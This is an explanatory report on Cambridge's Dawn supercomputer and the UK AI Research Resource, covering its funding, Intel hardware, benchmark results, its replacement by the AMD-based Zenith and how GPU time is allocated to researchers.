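# The Dawn supercomputer and the UK AI Research Resource

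## What is Dawn, and why did the UK government pay for it?

Dawn is an artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, which built it with the chipmaker Intel and the computer manufacturer Dell. The UK government announced it on 1 November 2023, when the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, opened at Bletchley Park. Dawn and a larger machine in Bristol, Isambard-AI, formed the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives UK researchers and small firms free computing time on publicly funded AI supercomputers. Zenith, a Cambridge machine with AMD chips, has filled Dawn's role since June 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, now invites new users to apply for time on Isambard-AI and Zenith (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*), though the university still lists both Dawn and Zenith as part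 of AIRR.

### Compute, GPUs and two kinds of speed

"Compute" means the processing power and storage available for running programs, here mostly programs that train and run AI models. Training a model consists mainly of repeatedly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's central processor can do almost any task but works on only a few things at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of small calculations in parallel, so most AI training runs on GPUs, which policy documents often call accelerators. Facilities ration them by the GPU hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

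Engineers measure the speed of these machines in flops, or floating point operations per second. One operation is roughly an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A good phone performs about a trillion a second. A petaflop is a thousand times that (10^15), and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops (10^18).

Such figures mean little without the numerical precision. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits, or in 16 bits, which gives three or four. Physicists who simulate a plasma usually want 64 bits, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks work well enough with 16-bit numbers, which a GPU processes much faster. The TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test called Linpack. Isambard-AI's designers expected 200 petaflops on that test and 21 exaflops, about a hundred times as much, for AI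 work, according to ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding*.

Dawn reached 19.45 petaflops on Linpack, according to March 2025 slides by its director, Paul Calleja (Calleja (2025)). That put it level with ARCHER2, the UK's national machine for scientific simulation. Cambridge's claim to have the UK's fastest AI supercomputer was still probably right, because ARCHER2 runs on ordinary processors and no public GPU cluster in the country had close to Dawn's thousand chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*, a 2024 profile, called the claim "dubious" because Intel had apparently published no low-precision results.

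### A country short of GPUs

The public funding originated in a review that the government commissioned in the summer of 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the panel, and the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* came out in March 2023. The panel put the UK's share of world compute at 1.3% in November 2022. The country had no machine among the world's 25 fastest. ARCHER2 ranked 28th, and Frontier, the top-ranked American machine, was 56 times as powerful. In 2005 the UK had been level with Japan and behind only the US.

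The 1.3% figure is a rough measure of the UK's standing in AI. The panel took its international comparisons from the TOP500, so the figure is most likely a share of 64-bit speed among machines whose owners chose to enter them. It would leave out private clusters that AI companies don't enter, and two exascale machines (at least one exaflop each) that China reportedly runs but has not submitted.

The number of chips is better evidence. UK researchers could use 984 public Nvidia A100s, then the standard GPU for training: 456 at one facility, 320 at Cambridge and 208 at a third. Another 504 GPUs of an older model were available elsewhere. Italy's Leonardo had 14,000 A100s, and Meta had used 21,400. The panel also described a project in which researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind used neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of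 chemistry. The project used 850,000 GPU hours on a German supercomputer. The same work would have occupied all the UK's public A100s for 36 days.

The panel suggested commercial cloud services as a stopgap while the government bought machines. But researchers reported that renting at scale cost too much, and in the chemistry case the links between cloud GPUs were also too slow. Some universities had free use of private machines, such as Nvidia's Cambridge-1, but the panel thought this arrangement too ad hoc to rely on.

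The panel therefore recommended that the government set up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators, key datasets and skilled staff. It based its judgement of 3,000 on what UK academics already had, what competitors were buying and what a large training run takes. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100 GPUs over four months, and a Chinese group had trained GLM-130B on 768 in a little over two months. Three thousand chips would allow a run of that size and still leave enough for every UK AI researcher to experiment. The resource would still have been smaller than what companies had. OpenAI had used 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and the panel cited a suggestion from Anthropic that the American public sector would need around 100,000 to be truly competitive.

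The government promised a first £100 million in the Spring Budget of March 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. In the same Budget, the Chancellor confirmed about £900 million for a separate exascale machine, as the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government* reports.

Safety played little part in the case for public compute at this stage. The panel argued from growth, talent and international competition. It noted that compute-intensive AI brings new risks and suggested research into ways to monitor how developers use compute, but none of its ten recommendations deals with those risks. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, hosted by the research organisation GovAI (2023), criticised the review for giving risk "only a short paragraph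 in a long report". It called for tiered access to public compute and a duty on AI companies to report training runs.

### The lab that designed Dawn

Cambridge was by then well into designing a machine for its own reasons. The university, Pembroke College, Intel and Dell had founded the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab in 2020. The name was aspirational, since a zettaflop is a thousand exaflops. Calleja directs the lab and Research Computing Services, the university department that runs its large computers. In Intel's *University of Cambridge Strives for Zettascale*, Calleja explains that the partners set up the lab to identify what makes very big machines hard to program and operate, and to fix those problems, as far as possible with standard parts and open-source software. Its research themes include energy efficiency, storage, networking and oneAPI, a set of Intel tools meant to let the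 same code run on chips from different makers. Calleja's slides describe a six-year, $10 million programme, a small sum compared with the price of a supercomputer.

The partners call their method co-design, meaning that the people who will use and run a machine work on it with the manufacturers before it is built. For Dawn this took two years and covered the server, the cooling, the network and the cloud software that gives users access to the machine. StackHPC, a small Bristol company, worked on the software. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs the country's fusion research, took part as a customer with demanding computing needs. It wants to design a prototype fusion power plant largely in simulation. Rob Akers, its director of computing programmes, told the University of Cambridge that Dawn would also let UKAEA work with American laboratories using Aurora, a much larger Intel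 machine he called Dawn's "big sister".

If the two years ended with the installation in late 2023, the design work began in late 2021, some months before the government commissioned its review and before anyone was planning an AI safety summit. Calleja's department later gave evidence to the review, which Calleja told Data Center Dynamics "was always going to say we needed to dramatically increase our spend". So when ministers wanted AI capacity quickly, Cambridge had a design ready and two manufacturers keen to show it off. That seems to be a good part of why Dawn, with its unusual choice of Intel GPUs, became a national machine.

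### What ministers announced at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, issued on the summit's first day, announced an increase in AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million. Isambard-AI would get £225 million, which Computer Weekly's *Bristol and Cambridge to host 2024 AI supercomputers* confirms was part of the £300 million. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, promised over 6,000 GPUs across the two machines, about twice what the panel had asked for.

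The government, UKRI and the university all announced Dawn without giving its price. Subtracting £225 million from £300 million does not give the price either, because none of them itemised the rest. It is also unclear how much of the hardware the state bought. Data Center Dynamics reported that Intel and Dell "offered to fully fund phase one", while Calleja told the magazine, more cautiously, that the vendor had "invested significantly". *New AI Research Resource* (2023), from the university's AI programme, ai@cam, counted funding for Dawn among the government's announcements. These accounts are compatible if the companies paid for much of the equipment and public money paid for other things, such as running it, but that is a guess.

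Sources also differ on the total. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the initial stage at £250 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) likewise called AIRR "a £250m project" in a contract notice, reproduced in Stotles' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. But in June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* still referred to a "first £300 million phase". None of these sources explains the £50 million difference.

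The UK government promised that the new machines would be "30 times more powerful" than "the UK's current largest public AI computing tools". UKRI promised at least a thirtyfold increase in the UK's AI supercomputing capacity, which is a bigger claim because it covers every public machine, not just the largest. Neither named the baseline machines or the numerical precision.

The review's chip counts allow a rough check of the thirtyfold claim. Isambard-AI and Dawn have 6,472 GPUs between them. For a thirtyfold gain over all 984 public A100s, each new chip would have to do the work of about four and a half A100s. For the same gain over the largest single cluster, which has 456 A100s, about two would be enough. Most of the new chips are from Nvidia's next generation after the A100 and are several times faster at AI work, though the exact multiple depends on the numerical precision. The claim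 therefore looks safe when the comparison is with the largest cluster, but against all public A100s it holds at some precisions and fails at others. Ministers came to prefer the broader comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in Parliament, Vallance (2024) stated that the two machines "will increase our AI compute capacity by 30 times".

At the summit, safety became the UK government's leading argument for the machines. It said that researchers would use them to analyse advanced AI models and test their safety features, as well as for drug discovery and clean energy. It promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that grew into the AI Safety Institute. For Dawn in particular, though, the government and the university both named fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling. Safety was a purpose of AIRR as a whole, and ministers attached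 it to Dawn late. The first £100 million came months before the summit and for other reasons. The timing suggests that the summit helped to bring in the other £200 million.

Cambridge called its machine Dawn Phase 1 and hoped for a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance. Later in November, the government added £500 million for AIRR in the Autumn Statement, but the next government shelved that funding in 2024.

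### When did Dawn open?

It depends on who is counting, because writers have used "launched" and "operational" for several different events.

On the day of the announcement the government expected Dawn to be running within two months, while Calleja described it as "deployed and ready to use now". The hardware was already there, or very nearly. Calleja says delivery took eight weeks from the purchase order, and a TOP500 result took another three. Dawn entered the November 2023 list at number 40, which suggests the order was placed around the end of August, two months before Donelan's announcement. In June 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that DSIT holds no central information on when either site procured its chips (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), so its records can't confirm this estimate.

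The university then called for pioneer projects on 29 November 2023 and took 44 in the first cohort, according to ai@cam's *AI Research Resource* (2025). Dawn entered what Calleja calls "early science mode" at the start of 2024. On 23 February 2024 the university announced that scientists in Cambridge and across the UK were getting access. The trade press treated this as the launch; insideHPC's *Dawn Rising*, for instance, dates the start of operations to that announcement. But in July 2024 Dawn was "not yet publicly operational", according to an earlier answer from the same minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A limited service ran on around 400 of its 1,024 GPUs, for early users and for commissioning. Narayan did not explain why the rest were not in service, eight months after the whole machine had run the TOP500 test. By March 2025 Dawn had 140 users on 65 projects,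 and the first projects chosen through AIRR's national call were arriving.

The opening of AIRR was delayed repeatedly. Ministers first said that both machines would be running from summer 2024. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response, they promised access for researchers and small firms in early 2025. In April of that year, Clark (2025) moved full operation to "the summer" in another parliamentary answer, *Data Centres*. The government met that date. On 17 July 2025 Peter Kyle, by then the technology secretary, switched on the full Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the government declared AIRR "fully up and running" in *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*. All 1,024 of Dawn's GPUs were in service by then, twenty months after the announcement and two years after the date Ghahramani's panel had set.

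## How does Dawn work, and why did Cambridge replace it with an AMD machine?

Dawn has 1,024 GPUs, all Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550s. *Portability and Scalability of OpenMP Offloading on State-of-the-art Accelerators* (2023) explains that Intel designed this family of chips for both scientific simulation and AI, and makes them by stacking smaller pieces of silicon in one package. The Max 1550 has separate circuits for the two kinds of work. Its vector engines do 64-bit arithmetic at a theoretical peak of about 54 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second). Its matrix engines multiply tables of 16-bit numbers at up to 832 teraflops, about fifteen times as fast. Both figures come from *Performance Optimization of Deep Learning Sparse Matrix Kernels on Intel Max Series* (2023).

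Each chip also has 128 gigabytes of very fast memory. At two bytes per parameter, that would hold a language model with about 60 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But training a model takes several times more memory than storing it, because the software keeps extra running values for every parameter. Researchers therefore split large models across many GPUs, which constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips.

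Calleja's slides describe how Cambridge and its partners built the rest of Dawn. It has 256 Dell PowerEdge XE9640 servers, each with four GPUs, two ordinary Intel processors, a terabyte of conventional memory and four solid-state drives. Every GPU has its own 200-gigabit-per-second network link, and all 1,024 links can run at full speed at once. The network needed 34 kilometres of cable. Dawn's storage consists of 5 petabytes of spinning disk and 3 petabytes of solid-state drives, which can deliver over 3,000 gigabytes per second. At that rate they could in principle fill all of Dawn's GPU memory in about 45 seconds.

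Dawn draws a megawatt. Cambridge had long kept water out of its servers and cooled only the rack doors, but Dawn's chips ran too hot for that. Engineers retrofitted the data centre with pipes that carry liquid, at 240 litres a minute, to metal plates on the hottest components. Dawn uses Dell's first generation of water-cooled GPU servers. Aurora, an exascale supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, uses the same Intel GPU design, and the Cambridge team worked with the team at Argonne.

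Dawn runs as a private cloud, whereas users of a conventional supercomputer log in to one fixed system and put their jobs in a queue. Dawn uses Scientific OpenStack, which Cambridge develops with StackHPC and which lets staff divide the same hardware into separate environments. One group can have an ordinary job queue while another, working with patient records, has an isolated space that meets medical security rules. Users can reach Cambridge's other research computers through the same control panel, according to Data Center Dynamics.

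### Why Dawn reaches only a third of its peak speed

Dawn's 1,024 chips, at 54 teraflops each, have a combined theoretical peak of about 55 petaflops. The TOP500 ranking's entry, *Dawn*, lists a slightly lower peak of 53.85 petaflops and a measured speed of 19.46 petaflops, or 36% of that peak.

The Linpack test behind the measured figure has a computer solve *n* equations in *n* unknowns, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. Cambridge's run used an *n* of 3,932,928, or about 4 × 10^19 operations. It took about 35 minutes at the measured speed, compared with under 13 at Dawn's peak speed. The equations' coefficients would have filled roughly nine-tenths of the memory on Dawn's GPUs, so the team almost certainly used the whole machine.

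A peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit finishes an operation on every tick of the chip's clock. In practice, chips wait for data, and they slow their clocks when full load would take them over their power limit. Haste may also have lowered Dawn's result, since the Cambridge team had only three weeks between delivery and the TOP500 result. SuperMUC-NG Phase 2, a German machine with Intel GPUs of the same series, seems to support that. It reached 17.19 petaflops out of a peak of 27.96, or 61%, on the June 2026 list (TOP500, 2026).

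That comparison is misleading because the German machine's percentage is higher only due to a lower peak figure in its entry, about 29 teraflops per chip against nearly 53 in Dawn's. The German machine's core count implies 960 GPUs, so it reached about 18 teraflops per chip, compared with Dawn's 19. Since two separate teams got about the same speed from the chip, most of the shortfall is probably because the chip can't sustain Intel's peak figure.

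None of this shows how fast Dawn is at AI. The same multiplication gives a 16-bit peak of 0.85 exaflops, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much of that Dawn reaches in training.

### Dawn beside Isambard-AI

Dawn entered the TOP500 at 40th in November 2023 and fell on each later list because other owners installed faster machines. Its measured speed did not change. It ranked 51st, 65th and 82nd on the next three lists, 92nd in November 2025, 111th in June 2026 and about 117th that November.

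Isambard-AI began with 168 GPUs in 2024. TOP500 ranked the full machine 11th in June 2025, at 216.50 petaflops, which is eleven times Dawn's speed. It was still 11th that November and about 15th a year later. Neither machine's rank was likely to change much in late 2026, because only 27 systems on the November list were new, the fewest ever according to TOP500.

The Bristol team chose its chips for different reasons than Cambridge did. *Isambard-AI* (2024), the machine's design paper, states that when the team was buying, in the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia's H100 was the most capable GPU "with a mature software stack for AI". Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which joins an H100 to an ordinary processor over a very fast link that lets the GPU use the processor's memory as well as its own. Four superchips make up a server with about 850 gigabytes of memory that a program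 can treat as one block. Each server's network connection runs at 800 gigabits per second, the same as in Dawn.

Bristol's Isambard-AI is a little over six times as fast as Dawn at ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, by Nvidia's figure of about 1 petaflop per chip, or 5.4 exaflops for the whole machine. The difference is mostly because Isambard-AI has five times as many chips. Data Center Dynamics' *UK's fastest supercomputer Isambard-AI comes online* gives 21 exaflops of "AI compute", which would make it about 25 times as fast as Dawn. That figure works out at nearly 4 petaflops per chip, which Nvidia quotes only for 8-bit numbers and with a shortcut that skips zeros.

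Dawn and Bristol's Isambard-AI have overlapping intended uses. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists climate modelling and drug discovery alongside AI security and language model training. Dawn's partners put more emphasis on simulation, especially for fusion, although by March 2025 Calleja reported that most of the work on Dawn was AI.

### What the Intel chips meant for users

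Most AI code depends somewhere on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools and libraries, which work only with Nvidia's chips. Dawn's users needed Intel's oneAPI instead.

How much trouble this caused researchers depended on the software they used. Most write their models in PyTorch, a framework that turns their instructions into operations for the chip being used. Someone who works purely in PyTorch may have to change only a few lines to move from Nvidia to Intel. But a researcher who has written custom CUDA routines, or who relies on a library that contains them, must rewrite those parts or find a substitute.

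The best evidence from Dawn itself comes from Calleja. In slides from March 2025, he expressed surprise at "how easy it is" to get PyTorch code written for Nvidia chips running, with "acceptable" performance before any tuning. But he runs the machine and gave no timings, and "acceptable" could mean a large loss of speed. He also listed a study by researchers from UKAEA and Argonne, who ran a fusion simulation on Dawn to measure how much faster a fixed problem runs as more GPUs share it, but he gave no figures from it.

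Benchmark papers from Dawn are hard to find, though a government that wants to buy from several chipmakers needs this information. *Performance Optimization of Deep Learning Sparse Matrix Kernels on Intel Max Series* gives some idea of the effort needed to reach top speed. The Max 1550 consists of two chips in one package, and programmers have to divide work between them to get full performance. The study's analysis covered only one of them.

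Calleja knew about these drawbacks and thought them worth accepting. He told Data Center Dynamics that Nvidia was making its products more proprietary to lock customers in, and that the UK should buy from several vendors for reasons of price, delivery time and security. His rule was to spend two-thirds of the money on the market leader and one-third on building up alternatives. Large scientific programs last about 30 years and hardware about four, so he wanted code that could move between chips, which oneAPI is designed to allow. By number of chips, AIRR fell well short of one-third for alternatives, with 84% from Nvidia and 16% from Intel.

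Dawn's weak point turned out to be its dependence on Intel. In March 2023, months before Cambridge placed its order, Intel had cancelled Rialto Bridge, the planned successor to Dawn's Max 1550 GPU. In 2024 it began winding down the Max 1550's product line, and in January 2025 it told investors that the next design, Falcon Shores, would be an internal test chip and would not be sold. By the time AIRR was fully open, Dawn's users were adapting their code to a GPU with no direct successor on sale.

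There is still an argument for using several suppliers, since dependence on Nvidia has its own risks, but this shows that a second supplier helps only if it keeps making the product. The state's loss was probably limited, given what Intel and Dell had put in. Researchers lost time, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

### From "Phase 2" to Zenith

Cambridge had hoped for a tenfold second phase in 2024, which would have put Dawn among the world's top ten supercomputers, but the funding never arrived.

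Instead, on 26 January 2026, the government announced £36 million for the Cambridge supercomputer. *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), its press release, promised a sixfold increase in AIRR capacity at Cambridge by spring. The new GPUs would be AMD's MI355X, again in Dell servers with StackHPC's software. DSIT provided £16 million and UKRI £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The press release also mentioned a new "National Computational Resource supercomputer" at Cambridge, which is a separate programme from AIRR. Part of the UKRI money may have been for that programme, in which case AIRR's users would be sharing the new machine.

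The government said it chose AMD to improve resilience by "diversifying the types of technology" in national computing. Calleja had earlier made the same argument for Intel. By then Intel had no equivalent chip, and buying from Nvidia would have left AIRR's new capacity entirely dependent on one firm. AMD has its own alternative to CUDA, called ROCm, so users with specialised code would have to port it again.

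Electricity was also a constraint. In March 2026 Dawn's data hall could supply and cool only 1.3 megawatts, and Dawn alone needs about one. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* (2026) describes a project to raise the limit to 1.8 megawatts. The work disrupted Dawn repeatedly. Staff began a week of maintenance on 21 July 2025, four days after ministers had declared AIRR fully running. In August a chiller failed, and the university suspended or restricted jobs for days. It also planned two days of tests in April 2026 with too little power to run Dawn, followed by another shutdown while engineers moved racks to the new supply.

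Even 1.8 megawatts looks too little for both machines. Sunrise, a Cambridge-designed twin of Zenith, the new AMD system, will draw 1.4 megawatts, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. If Zenith needs similar power and shares Dawn's hall, the two could not run at full load together, even before counting the university's other computers there. No official has given this as the reason for replacing Dawn, but it would explain why an announced expansion came to look like a replacement.

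Cambridge launched Zenith in June 2026. The minister James Frith and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the launch. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith as a single machine for both simulation and AI.

### What does "six times" measure?

Neither the government nor the university defined it, and BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026), a reprint from Data Center Dynamics, noted that the precise specifications were not public at launch. The June TOP500 list has an unnamed Cambridge machine with MI355X chips, evidently Zenith, in 68th place. The list gives its measured speed as 34.77 petaflops, 1.8 times Dawn's, but its theoretical peak is lower than Dawn's.

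The entry doesn't list the number of GPUs, but its core count fits 72 servers with eight GPUs each, or 576 GPUs in total. The 16-bit figures in the table below are the number of GPUs multiplied by the manufacturer's peak speed for each GPU.

| | Dawn | Zenith | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | about 576 AMD MI355X | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 |
| 64-bit peak (petaflops) | 53.85 | 46.16 | 278.58 |
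| 64-bit measured (petaflops) | 19.46 | 34.77 | 216.50 |
| Share of peak reached | 36% | 75% | 78% |
| 16-bit peak (exaflops) | 0.85 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

At 16-bit precision, Zenith's peak speed is about 1.7 times Dawn's, and the two machines together would reach 2.7 times Dawn's peak. AMD's chip can also calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and each halving of the precision roughly doubles its speed. Zenith's 8-bit peak is a little over three times Dawn's 16-bit peak, and its 4-bit peak is nearly seven times Dawn's 16-bit peak. The "six times" figure probably depends on very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one. A comparison of real programs could also give six, but nobody has published one.

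Zenith is still a clear improvement for many users. Each AMD chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server holds about 2.3 terabytes, four and a half times as much as a Dawn server. A model that had to be spread over several Dawn servers may fit on one Zenith server. But AIRR awards time in GPU hours, and Zenith's 576 chips supply little more than half as many hours as Dawn's 1,024 did. Users can do more with each hour, but how much more depends on the job.

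### Sunrise and the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab

Sunrise has the same architecture as Zenith but is not part of AIRR. The energy department funds it, UKAEA owns it and Cambridge operates it, according to AMD (2026), and only fusion researchers will use it. The government put £45 million into it, £9 million more than Zenith received. TOP500 lists Sunrise at Culham, UKAEA's site in Oxfordshire, and ranked it 67th in June 2026 with exactly the same speed and core count as Zenith. AMD described Sunrise as still under construction that month, so the partners may have measured one machine and entered the result for both.

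At Zenith's launch, AMD, Dell and the university also announced the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, which will test AI systems for research and public services and develop open-source software around AMD's chips and ROCm. The Open Zettascale Lab set out to do similar work with Intel and oneAPI. If the new lab succeeds, it could reduce the porting problem that Dawn's users had, but AMD's support makes it a less likely source of neutral comparisons between chipmakers.

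### Is Dawn still in service?

Zenith is a separate machine from Dawn, with different servers and a faster network. It has its own entry in the June 2026 TOP500, and Dawn's entry is unchanged. The January press release described an expansion of Dawn, and Dell's UK head of public sector talked of integrating AMD chips "into the DAWN supercomputer". Techzine's *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD* mistakenly took this to mean that AMD's chips would replace Intel's inside the existing machine.

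Cambridge University Hospitals' *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare*, published in the week of the launch, says that Zenith "replaces Cambridge's previous supercomputer, DAWN". A month later, the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page still described both machines as part of AIRR. By November 2026, the UK government's AIRR page offered time only on Isambard-AI and Zenith, though it still listed Intel as a partner.

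These accounts are consistent if Zenith replaced Dawn in AIRR while Dawn kept running for a time, perhaps so that existing projects could finish. New applicants can no longer count on getting time on Dawn. It is less clear whether Dawn's Intel GPUs are still running, because a TOP500 listing can be based on a result that is years old, and neither the university nor the government appears to have announced a shutdown date.

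## Who can use the AI Research Resource, and what have they done with it?

Researchers at UK universities, companies, charities and public bodies can apply for free AIRR time. Officials at UKRI and in central government decide who gets it. The universities run the machines and carry out their own checks. Cambridge chose Dawn's first 44 projects, but the universities don't choose projects for the national routes.

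DSIT led the government's side of the AI Research Resource until 2026. By late September that year, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) had replaced it in the guidance for applicants, and a joint team from UKRI and BIST now makes the final decisions.

### How officials share out the time

While engineers were still testing the machines, UKRI looked for early users on DSIT's behalf. Its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* invited researchers who could show "a clear need for AI compute" to come forward. Since July 2025, applications have gone through the AIRR Portal, a website that Bristol and Cambridge built with DSIT, UKRI and European partners.

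Alam (2026) describes in *AIRRPORT* how teams get access. Officials open a call, and applicants submit a proposal and the information needed for compliance checks. Officials assess both and make awards. The university that runs the chosen machine then does its own checks, gives the team access and logs its usage, and officials can audit those logs on demand. The aim is to get from idea to access in days or weeks. By February 2026, the portal had handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users. A year earlier, Dawn had supported 65 projects and 140 users.

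DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out the policy behind the awards. One of its principles is "Inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but officials will not spread the time thinly. DSIT wanted a general track for short projects, a second for large scientific programmes in fields the government has chosen, and dedicated time for two government bodies. These are the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that invests in UK start-ups and gives them compute. Each decides how to use its time.

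DSIT did not say what percentage that guarantee covered, but the hours offered in open calls give a rough idea of what was left. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply about 28 million GPU hours in six months if every chip ran continuously. Two large calls that closed in the winter of 2025–26 offered 10 million hours between them for six-month projects, just over a third of that total. The rest had to cover the smaller routes, AISI, Sovereign AI and downtime, so these figures don't show whether the government's own bodies had a large or quite a small share of AIRR.

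### The routes and what they buy

Two routes are always open. Gateway is for anyone who wants to try out an AI supercomputer or test code before asking for more, and UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within a month. Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized firms developing AI products, and UKRI aims to get them started within two weeks.

Larger awards have come through calls with deadlines. Innovator, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, closed in January 2026. The first call for the government's AI for Science strategy, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), closed in December 2025. A single call then replaced both and closed in July 2026; its terms are in the UK government's *AI open access call*. The last column of the table shows how many GPUs an award would keep running continuously for its whole duration.

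| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours per project | Duration | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Academia, industry and others | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| Innovator | Academia, industry and others | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI for Science (2025) | Academia, industry, charities and public bodies | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 46 to 228 |
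| AI open access (2026) | Academia, industry, public sector and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours is roughly enough to run one of Dawn's four-GPU servers continuously for three months. It would occupy all 1,024 of Dawn's GPUs for just under ten hours, or the whole of Isambard-AI for less than two. That is plenty for adapting a modest language model to a new task, but far too little for training a large one from scratch.

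One of the largest AIRR awards could now cover either the chemistry project that UK researchers ran on a German supercomputer, which took 850,000 GPU hours, or the training of the language model BLOOM, which took about 1.1 million. The AIRR chips are also faster than the ones those projects used. But the 2026 call offered time only on Isambard-AI, so nobody could use it to get an award of that size at Cambridge.

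The machines also differ in how much work they can do in an hour. By peak 16-bit speed, one of Zenith's AMD chips does nearly two and a half times as much as one of Isambard-AI's, yet Gateway offers 10,000 hours on either machine. An applicant whose code runs well on AMD's chips should probably ask for Zenith.

Start-ups can also get access through Sovereign AI, which offers up to a million GPU hours to each of a small number of companies it considers strategically significant. The government has also begun to pay for time on commercial clouds, which Ghahramani's panel had suggested as a stopgap. Its July 2026 pilot, the *Cloud access call*, gave small and medium-sized firms one week to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud compute per project.

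### Lotteries, rival reviewers and the cost of free compute

A member of the UKRI and BIST team reads each Gateway application and puts it in one of three tiers. Top-tier projects get time first. If there are too many, the team draws lots, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. Middle-tier projects may get whatever time remains, also partly by lot. This process is quick, and officials do not have to rank dozens of similar proposals, which they could not do reliably from a light reading.

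Innovator and the 2026 call also drew lots, but their applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each applicant scored about five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own chance of being selected. UKRI put applicants in separate pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. The 2025 AI for Science call had used an independent panel of experts. Peer scoring avoids the slow search for such experts, but applicants may be poor judges of proposals outside their field.

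As a further safeguard against waste, Innovator teams that had not used a smaller AIRR award had to spend their first month showing that their code worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours, before UKRI released the rest of their allocation.

Companies that receive free compute must also spend their own money on the project, because the awards count as subsidies. On Gateway, compute can make up at most 70% of a small firm's costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, so the firm must contribute at least £3 for every £7 of compute. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45%, so the firm must contribute more than the compute is worth. Academics are exempt from this rule, but AIRR doesn't fund their staff either.

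UKRI and DSIT also reserve the right to pause the larger awards in favour of high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements". DSIT had public health threats and security scenarios in mind.

### Did safety researchers get their priority access?

In November 2023 the government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, priority access to the resource. UKRI predicted that Dawn would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety".

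*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper by Bristol's engineers on how people log in to Isambard-AI, states that the machine must support AISI's mission and that this adds requirements for access control and cybersecurity. It also explains that only Official, the lowest of the government's three security classifications, applies to the Isambard machines, because they are a national research resource. AISI would presumably have to go elsewhere for any work with secret material, such as some tests of a model's knowledge of weapons.

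The July 2025 guarantee was firmer than the promise of 2023. DSIT said AISI would use its computing time to evaluate models, analyse the risks of the most advanced systems, and red-team models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. All of these are statements of intent, and they don't show how many GPU hours AISI has used or whether it used any on Dawn.

AISI's published results don't settle this either, because its best-known work, testing companies' models, needs few GPUs of its own. AISI's staff can send a model questions and tasks through an interface, while the company's computers do the heavy calculation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates AISI's evaluations of advanced models to November 2023, before Dawn had begun early science work and before Isambard-AI was built. AISI could evidently start testing without AIRR, so a long list of tested models is weak evidence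 that it has used AIRR since.

Other kinds of safety research do need GPUs. To see how a model represents a lie internally, a researcher has to run it on a machine that gives them access to its internal values. Someone studying whether safety training survives later tampering has to retrain the model, usually many times with small variations. Companies rarely let outsiders do either with their best models, so academics mostly work on models whose parameters are public, and they have to find the hardware themselves. For people outside AISI, a free public supercomputer could matter most for these kinds of research.

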